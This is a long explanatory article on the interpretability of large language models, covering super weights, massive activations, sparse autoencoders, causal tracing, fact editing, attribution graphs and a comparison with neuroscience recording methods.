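Some of those 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, so its size alone doesn't explain the damage. Most of the tests are multiple choice, where guessing still earns points. On the test that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the unaltered model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

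Finding a super weight takes one prompt. Each output of `down_proj` is a sum of products,

yⱼ = Σ xₖ Wⱼₖ, summed over all k,

where x is the expanded vector and W is the matrix. If one input and the weight it meets are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum. For example, an input of 300 and a weight of 2 give 600, while an input of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give 0.02. Yu and colleagues therefore record the largest input and output of `down_proj` in every layer and look for a layer where both spike. The position of the large input gives the column and the position of the large output gives the row. They then delete that weight and repeat the search until the large outputs have mostly gone.

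Most of the models examined have no more than three super weights. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Super weights stayed in the same positions after a model was trained to follow instructions.

### The large activation it produces

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described the output spikes in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that a few numbers in the hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, these massive activations always appear at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or newline. The largest was 2,622, while the median magnitude in the same hidden state was 0.2.

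The super weight of Llama-2-7B is in row 2533 and column 7890 of `down_proj` in layer 1. Row 2533 is also the coordinate of one of the model's massive activations. Llama-2-13B has the same match at coordinate 4743. In Llama-7B, deleting the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%.

A value like 2,622 stands out in a copied hidden state but contains almost no information about the prompt. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141. The model depends on these massive activations but uses them as constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set them to their averages, accuracy was 68.94%.

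The constants affect attention. In later layers, many heads put most of their weight on the tokens with massive activations, a pattern known as an attention sink. A sink gives a head a default place to put its attention weights, which must add up to 1.

The massive activation explains only part of the super weight's importance. After deleting the super weight from Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues restored the massive activation by hand, which raised average accuracy from 35.1% to 50.1%. They count this as recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. Two of the seven scores with the activation restored match the unaltered model's to the second decimal place, which could be a copying mistake. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31%.

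Massive activations also make low-precision number formats less accurate. Suppose a program stores each value of a vector in 8 bits, and all the values lie between −1 and 1 except for one of 2,622. The 256 steps would be about 10 apart, so all the ordinary values would round to the same number. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues removed the large value before rounding and restored it afterwards. In Llama-7B, ordinary 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83, while their method raised it only to 5.74.

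### Tracing the spike one step further back

In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues looked for what sets off the spike in six models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that each model has one fixed coordinate whose value at the first token differs greatly from its value at other tokens when the vector enters the MLP block responsible for the spike. In Llama-2-7B, this is coordinate 310, which acts mainly through columns 10411 and 7890 of `down_proj`. The super weight is in column 7890 and row 2533, so there is a path from coordinate 310 through number 7890 of the expanded vector to coordinate 2533.

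The block can turn a moderate number into a huge one because it multiplies its input by itself. In these models, its formula is

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where h is the input, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive numbers. Suppose an entry of the expanded vector depends only on one coordinate, with a weight of 1 in both W_gate and W_up. If the coordinate is 2, the entry is 1.76 × 2 = 3.5. If it is 8, the entry is about 8 × 8 = 64.

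In Llama-3.2-1B, the coordinate is number 894. In one random sequence of tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. Mao and colleagues also used vectors of random numbers as input to the block. When they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, the output had massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 had no such effect.

However, their last experiment suggests that this coordinate isn't the only cause. They changed its value at the first token and measured the share of attention the token received in the next layer. The share stayed at about 0.89 for all values down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. The first token evidently remains a sink without a large value there, so its other coordinates probably contribute.

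Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the first token is special because causal attention lets it attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same fixed matrix to it whatever text follows. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary tokens developed massive activations at position 0. One or a few blocks near the end of the network then cancel these activations by adding numbers of similar size with the opposite sign.

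In their mathematical account, Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat SiLU(z) as equal to z for these tokens. Mao and colleagues tested that assumption in six models and found that it approximately holds only in Llama-2-7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues based their main account on that model, and they note that the details differ in other models.

They also trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch to see whether massive activations are necessary. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. With a different arrangement of the normalization steps, the largest activation was 92 and the perplexity was 10.0. Existing models depend on their massive activations, but a developer can train an equally good model without such large ones.

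### Super weights in newer models

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the deletion on four models from Yu and colleagues' list. Perplexity rose from between 8 and 13 to at least 3,500 in all four. Deleting the two largest `down_proj` weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had no effect.

They conclude that super weights don't occur in all language models. But they chose the weights in those five models by size, not by looking for activation spikes. Yu and colleagues had already shown that size is a poor way to identify super weights. One of the five models is Llama-3.2-1B, where Mao and colleagues traced the massive activations almost entirely to column 1417 of `down_proj`. Deleting the largest weights in that column would be a better test.

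Many newer models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the experts that cause massive activations.

| Model | Experts removed | Average score before | After | After removing random experts |
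|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |

The two models took different tests, so their scores are not comparable with each other.

An expert still contains millions of weights. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single weights inside the experts. In Qwen3, deleting one weight in each of the same three experts ruined the text. At ordinary settings, the model often stopped its answer immediately. The other mixture-of-experts models tested still wrote normally without their candidate weights. Wesel also found that some activation spikes appeared only with the prompt from Yu and colleagues' code, so one prompt may not always be enough to find a super weight.

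### More concepts than coordinates

Even a super weight's importance depends on the choice of coordinates. A random rotation of Llama-7B's residual stream, like the rotation in the "mat" and "sofa" example, would leave the model's text unchanged. But it would spread the weight's contribution to coordinate 3968 over all 4,096 coordinates, and the part in each would typically be 1/64 the size of the original. Deleting one weight would then have little effect.

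Most concepts in a real model seem to be spread across multiple coordinates. A model can also store more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and the model has to represent three concepts. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for animals, (−0.5, 0.87) for music and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. To represent a concept, the model multiplies that concept's vector by a strength and adds the result to the hidden state.

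| What the text is about | Hidden state | Readout for animals, music, law |
|---|---|---|
| Music, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 |
| Law, strength 2 | (−1, −1.73) | −1, −1, 2 |
| Music and law, strength 1 each | (−1, 0) | −1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three, strength 1 each | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The first coordinate is −1 in three different situations, so that number alone doesn't show what the text is about. The readout is the dot product of the hidden state with each concept's vector, with negative results treated as zero. It is correct when only music or only law is present. When both are present, it gives the right concepts at half their strength, and when all three concepts are present, it gives zero for every concept.

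Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues confirmed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks to compress and restore lists of numbers. When most of the numbers were usually zero, the networks stored more numbers than they had coordinates. Large models have far more coordinates than the two in the earlier example. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, so many concepts can share the space with little interference.

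### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, a researcher needs a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, from millions of copied activations. It first turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

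x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The first line is the encoder. Because of the ReLU, most entries of f can be zero, and f is therefore called the sparse code. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is one direction, or feature, and the matching entry of f is its strength. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on using many or strong features. To prevent the program from avoiding the penalty with tiny strengths and long decoder columns, researchers usually fix the columns' length at 1.

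In the example with three concepts, suppose both matrices contain the three vectors and the b's are zero. The hidden state (−1, 1.73) gives f = (0, 2, 0), which means music at strength 2, and the decoder rebuilds the state exactly. But f = (1, 3, 1) would rebuild it just as well, because the three vectors add up to zero. Without the penalty, training would not favor the simpler code. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first code and 0.5 for the second.

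The features in a trained dictionary have no labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages where it is strongest and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They can check the label by having another model use it to predict where the feature will be strong in new text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was strong in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge, so this feature's label also fitted its effect on the answers.

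### The part that features leave out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million features, explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The penalty causes some of this error. In the music example, with λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest at a strength of 1.95 instead of 2, so the program slightly underestimates the strength of every concept.

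Much of the missing part is not random. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation with a single matrix. They also found that the passages with high error were mostly the same for larger dictionaries as for smaller ones. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but these results suggest that size alone may not remove it. Researchers who build graphs from features therefore include the error as a separate item.

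The dictionary also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. They report that only about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared between runs. One run might learn a single feature for spiders and insects while another learns a separate feature for each, and both could be useful descriptions of the same activations. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as a practical way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

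Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that better design can make dictionaries much more stable. They matched features from different runs and reached an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure, which is the share of features with a close match, while 0.80 is an average over all features.

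Labels can also be wrong about what a feature does. A feature may be strong whenever a text is about law, but if later layers hardly use it, increasing it won't make the model write about law. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, scored features separately for how well they matched the input and how clearly they affected the output. Few features scored highly on both. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times more effective. Labels are usually based only on the input, so a label alone can't explain an answer.

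## Tracing an answer back to its causes

The most direct way to find out whether an activation affected an answer is to change the activation and rerun the rest of the model. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other. If the answer changes, that activation carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. Replacing the hidden state at "Dallas" with one from a question about Oakland was an example of activation patching.

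A patch tests only one place in the network, and a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 hidden states. Researchers have tried to cover the whole network by testing every state in turn or by calculating the contributions of all parts at once.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, starts with a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", during which the program saves all the hidden states. In a second run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. The program then repeats the noisy run many times, each time putting a single saved state back in its place. The effect of that state is

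P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

In an example with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one state raised it from 0.001 to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, half of the drop caused by the noise.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. States near the end of the network at the last token had strong effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. Unexpectedly, a second group of states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, also had strong effects. Restoring the layer 15 state at that token recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring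 attention outputs only 1.6.

To check the role of the MLP blocks, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state but kept the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of it. The states in the lowest layers therefore seem to work through the MLP blocks in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the last token.

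### Editing a fact

If an MLP block stores the fact, changing its weights should change the answer. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the block's last matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model recalls about it. In its simplest form, the edit is

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk),

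where v′ is the new value.

Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and W leaves every vector unchanged. To make W return the value (0, 1) for this key, the edit changes the rows of W from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The perpendicular key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), but a key that partly overlaps with the Space Needle's would give a different value than before. The full formula reduces such side effects by accounting for which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text.

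ROME produced the desired answer for 99.8% of 10,000 facts. But ordinary training restricted to one layer reached 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results predict where edits work in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, then tried to overwrite each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

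They found almost no relationship between tracing effects and edit success. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 still changed them.

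ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried tasks that resemble causal tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or making the model state it despite a noisy subject. Tracing helped most in the noisy-subject task, where it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

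The residual stream may explain why editing a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change the model's answer. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit at layer 20 that adds 6 to the logit for "Paris" changes the answer, although layer 20 never stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits can override information from other layers in this way, but they don't test the idea.

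They don't reject causal tracing. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. But they think that where a run carries information about a fact, which tracing shows, and where to change the model are different questions. Later work has measured the two separately. For example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports how well ROME works at each layer of Mamba, a language model without attention, and of the transformer Pythia.

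### An exact linear map for one prompt

Causal tracing needs a separate run for every state it tests. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) instead splits the final vector, from which the model computes the logits, into one contribution per input token. The contributions add up almost exactly to that vector, and the method doesn't change the model's weights or output.

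The method relies on the fact that each operation in many transformers can be written as A(x) · x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. For example, SiLU, the non-linear function in many MLP blocks, multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Treating 0.881 as a constant makes the function linear and still gives exactly the same output at x = 2. The ordinary derivative at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76, because the derivative also includes how the sigmoid changes with x.

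Golden freezes the other non-linear parts in the same way:

- In normalization, the number that divides the vector becomes a constant.
- In attention, the softmax weights become constants, and only the values still depend on the input.
- In an MLP block with two factors, SiLU(W_gate h) and W_up h, the first factor becomes a constant.

After these steps, everything left is multiplication by fixed matrices and addition. PyTorch can calculate the combined effect with a backward pass, after the researcher has told it which numbers to treat as constants. The result is

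y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ,

where y is the final vector, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and Jᵢ is a matrix. For eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, these are eight matrices of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, or 75.5 million numbers altogether. The calculation takes about ten seconds.

With 64-bit numbers, the sum differs from the model's own vector by less than one part in 10¹³. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), gives errors of about one part in a million for 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand for 16-bit numbers, so the error seems to come from rounding.

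The map holds only for the prompt that produced it. At x = 3, SiLU gives 2.86, but multiplying by the frozen factor 0.881 gives 2.64. In a full model, replacing one word changes the attention weights, the normalization and the MLP factors, which also changes the matrices for the other tokens. Golden notes that the matrices are extremely different even a short distance from the original embeddings.

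Golden interprets a matrix with the singular value decomposition, which splits it into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. A few pairs are usually much stronger than the rest. To measure how much the strongest pair stands out, Golden divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest squared strength. For strengths of 10, 3 and 1, this ratio is 110/100 = 1.1, so the matrix acts almost as if it had a single pair. The average ratio for the first token of 100 short phrases was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

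The unembedding can turn the output directions into lists of words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicted "only". The directions at its later layers gave "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "only", but one list also included "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Elvis". Directions from the early layers gave nothing intelligible.

More than one set of contributions can add up exactly to the same result. For example, part of a model might multiply two numbers from different tokens, 3 and 2, to get 6. Freezing the first number turns the calculation into "3 times the second number", which attributes the whole result to the second token. The first token gets all the credit if the second number is frozen instead. Both calculations are exact, but in the real model either token could change the result. Attention raises the same problem because a token may determine where a head attends without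 contributing to the values the head copies, and Golden's method gives the token no credit for this.

### Attribution graphs

A contribution from "Dallas" to "Austin" doesn't show whether the model represented Texas as an intermediate step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to show such steps. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

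The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks with transcoder features and compared the top predictions with those of the original model. They used only prompts that the original model had got right with less than 80% confidence, and the two versions agreed on half of them.

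That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the method adds a correction for each prompt. If an MLP block's real output is (2, 1) and the features give (1.8, 1.1), the program adds an error term of (0.2, −0.1). It also freezes the attention weights and the normalization, as Golden does. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

The graph consists of nodes for the input tokens, active features, error terms and candidate answers, with edges between them. An edge's value is

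strength of the source feature × weight between the two features,

where the weight includes every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The values of all edges into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether the feature becomes active.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning program keeps only the nodes with the most direct and indirect influence on the answer. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as all the features related to Texas.

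### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path in the graph runs from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to features that promote the answer "Austin". Another path runs from "capital" through features for naming a capital. "Dallas" also has a direct connection to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

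The following numbers are invented, but they show how to read such a graph. The features that promote "Austin" receive four inputs:

| Source | Strength × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Texas features | 4.0 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Features for naming a capital | 3.0 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dallas features, directly | 4.0 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Error term | | 0.2 |

Switching off the Texas features should reduce the total from 4.5 to 2.5. If 3.0 of the Texas features' strength of 4.0 comes from "Dallas", switching off the Dallas features removes their direct contribution of 0.8 and another 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 through Texas, which leaves 2.2. These are predictions about the corrected copy of the model, and the original may behave differently.

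Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the path in Claude itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The direct connection means the model also associates Dallas with Austin without the intermediate step, so both routes contribute to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs show only part of the computation.

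### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of switching features off in the original 18-layer model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the feature pairs. One layer after a change, the corrected copy and the original model had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

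An addition problem shows how far a graph can predict an answer. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 plus 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

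The tests were also rather easy to pass, because they usually changed whole groups of features, kept the attention weights fixed, and used the range of layers that had the largest effect. A test that let the attention weights change freely and used a layer chosen in advance would be harder to pass.

### Missing causes

Freezing the attention weights hides why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

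Error terms cause a different gap. They have edges to later features but none leading into them, so a path traced back to an error term ends there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in which odd capitalization and spelling disguised some of the words. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

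The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be decisive. Claude has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the prompt names someone familiar. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

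A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps that the model performs. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it gives the wrong causal structure if the model really uses the longer chain.

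### Attention and automatic labels

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a method for adding the missing explanations of attention to the graphs. Leaving out normalization and word order, the product of a query and a key can be split into a sum over pairs of features,

Σ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the strength of a feature at the position that attends, bⱼ is the strength of one at the position it attends to, and mᵢⱼ depends on the head's weights. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term could come from a feature for "this word is Aunt" paired with one for "the previous word was Aunt". The number of terms is a problem, because 235 active features at each position make 55,225 pairs for a single head.

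People outside Anthropic can now make their own graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for open-weight models. According to its documentation, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, users can also set features to any value and observe how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website that displays the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

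Much of the later work tries to automate the labelling and grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the Dallas prompt with Gemma-2-2B. A language model writes four or five similar prompts about other places to help show what each feature responds to. *ADAG* (2026) presents a program that groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then has a language model describe each group. It reports that researchers have found very similar steps from city to state to capital in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the Dallas result isn't limited to Claude. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also concerns automatic labels.

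Automatic explanations are hard to check. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.1 design experiments to explain the parts of smaller models, and compared its conclusions with published ones. It did fairly well, but no better overall than when it received a fixed set of results and answered at once. On at least one task, it seemed to have memorized the published findings, so its agreement with them didn't prove it had worked them out.

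### Why causes are harder to establish than locations

A researcher can use the program's records to identify which tensor a memory address belongs to at a given moment. But the measured effect of a component depends on what the researcher replaces it with and how the replacement changes the computation in the rest of the model.

When one component is switched off, others may take over its role. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and backup heads that do this when the first ones are switched off. If the main head adds 3 to the logit for "Mary", and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the main head is off, switching off the main head lowers the logit by just 0.5, which makes it look unimportant. Keeping the backup head at its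 normal output during the test would reveal the full effect of 3.

Even without backups, removing a component and restoring it can change the output by very different amounts. Suppose the only candidates are "Mary" and "John", and "John" has a logit of 5. "Mary" has a logit of 0, plus 3 from each of two heads. The probability of "Mary" is 73% with both heads, 12% with one and 0.7% with neither. Removing one head from the intact model lowers the probability of "Mary" by 61 percentage points, but restoring one to a model without either raises it by only 11. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring a component, so it can underestimate components that work together.

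The choice of comparison prompt matters just as much. If a researcher replaces the hidden state at "Dallas" with one from a prompt about Houston, the answer stays "Austin" because both cities are in Texas, even if the model needs the original hidden state to answer. Using a prompt about Oakland instead reveals that the hidden state carries the name of the U.S. state. A prompt about the largest city in Texas would test how the model handles the word "capital". Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it provides little evidence about the parts of the model that process the rest of the question.

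A component can also do different things in different texts. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may be accurate for the sentences the earlier researchers studied but not for text in general.

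Many tests also give the model activations that it would never produce itself. The noise in causal tracing is three times the normal spread of the embeddings. Ameisen and colleagues often set features to the negative of their usual strength in their interventions, although a transcoder feature is never negative in normal use. If the model then fails, the unusual activations may be the reason. For example, zeroing the massive activations in Llama-2-7B did far more harm than fixing them at their averages.

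Patching in an activation from another real prompt avoids extreme values, but the resulting mix of activations can still be unnatural. For example, the state at "Dallas" may represent Oakland while later positions still hold information about Texas from the original run. This mix never occurs when the model processes ordinary text, so its answer may partly reflect how it handles the contradiction.

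## Why a model is easier to inspect than a brain

Neuroscientists also try to find out what a signal encodes and whether it caused a behaviour, but they can measure only a tiny part of a brain at once. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of artificial neural networks, explained why he thought his job was much easier than a neuroscientist's. Most of his examples are networks that process images, but nearly all his points also apply to language models.

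### Olah's comparison

A researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network for any number of inputs, often millions. In a language model, "neuron" usually means one number in an MLP block's expanded vector. The recordings contain no measurement noise, although rounding can differ slightly between runs. If a question remains, the researcher can record the same neurons again, because they haven't changed.

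A model's connections are just as accessible. Neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons connect to which, but Olah notes that even a complete map wouldn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. A model's file contains every weight, though only the developer has this file if the model is closed. Researchers also know the formula for each neuron, so in principle they have everything they need to work out what the network does.

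Artificial networks also reuse their weights. Many image networks apply the same small detector to every part of a picture, so researchers need to study it only once. Olah counts about 1,000 different neurons in the early stages of InceptionV1, an image network from Google, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. A language model reuses its weights at every token position. SmolLM2-135M has 30 layers with 1,536 MLP neurons each, or 46,080 in total. A five-token prompt produces 230,400 activations, five from each neuron.

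Another advantage is that researchers can use feature visualization to find out what a neuron detects. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, or something that often appears near dogs. A program starts with random noise and changes the picture step by step to increase the neuron's activation. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it increased the activation. This is harder with text, and SIPIT has the same difficulty, because a program can't change a token gradually the way it can change a pixel's brightness.

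Researchers can also change an artificial network wherever they like. Olah mentions an experiment that removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons, and another that made a game-playing program blind to one enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Neuroscientists can switch genetically modified neurons on or off with light (optogenetics), but they reach far fewer neurons. Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, stimulated groups of 1 to 16 chosen neurons in awake mice and imaged hundreds of their neighbours. The response followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.285, so ten times as many spikes (neurons' brief electrical pulses) would affect only about twice as many neurons.

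Finally, everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and anyone who downloads Llama-7B will find its super weight in the same place. Every brain has different neurons, and even the researchers who find an interesting one soon lose access to it, because probes have to come out, animals die, and neurons change.

Olah is also glad that he doesn't have to decide whether an experiment justifies an animal's suffering, though he thinks researchers should consider whether artificial networks might someday deserve moral concern too.

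He repeated the comparison in a 2026 talk at Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference, according to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). He argued that researchers who can't work out how language models function probably can't work out how the brain functions either, and asked the audience for help. The attendee agreed with the comparison but thought it left out the reason many neuroscientists chose their field, which is to understand brains and animals rather than intelligent systems in general.

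### Neurons recorded at once

Nobody knows exactly how many neurons the human brain has. The usual figure, 86 billion, is the average of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that because the sample is so small, the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found, of five older women, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion.

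The most precise recordings come from electrodes inside the brain. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of Neuropixels, a widely used probe, with four times as many channels as the previous one. Two of these probes in a mouse's brain recorded an average of 1,139 neurons at once. A human brain has 54 to 87 million times as many neurons as that.

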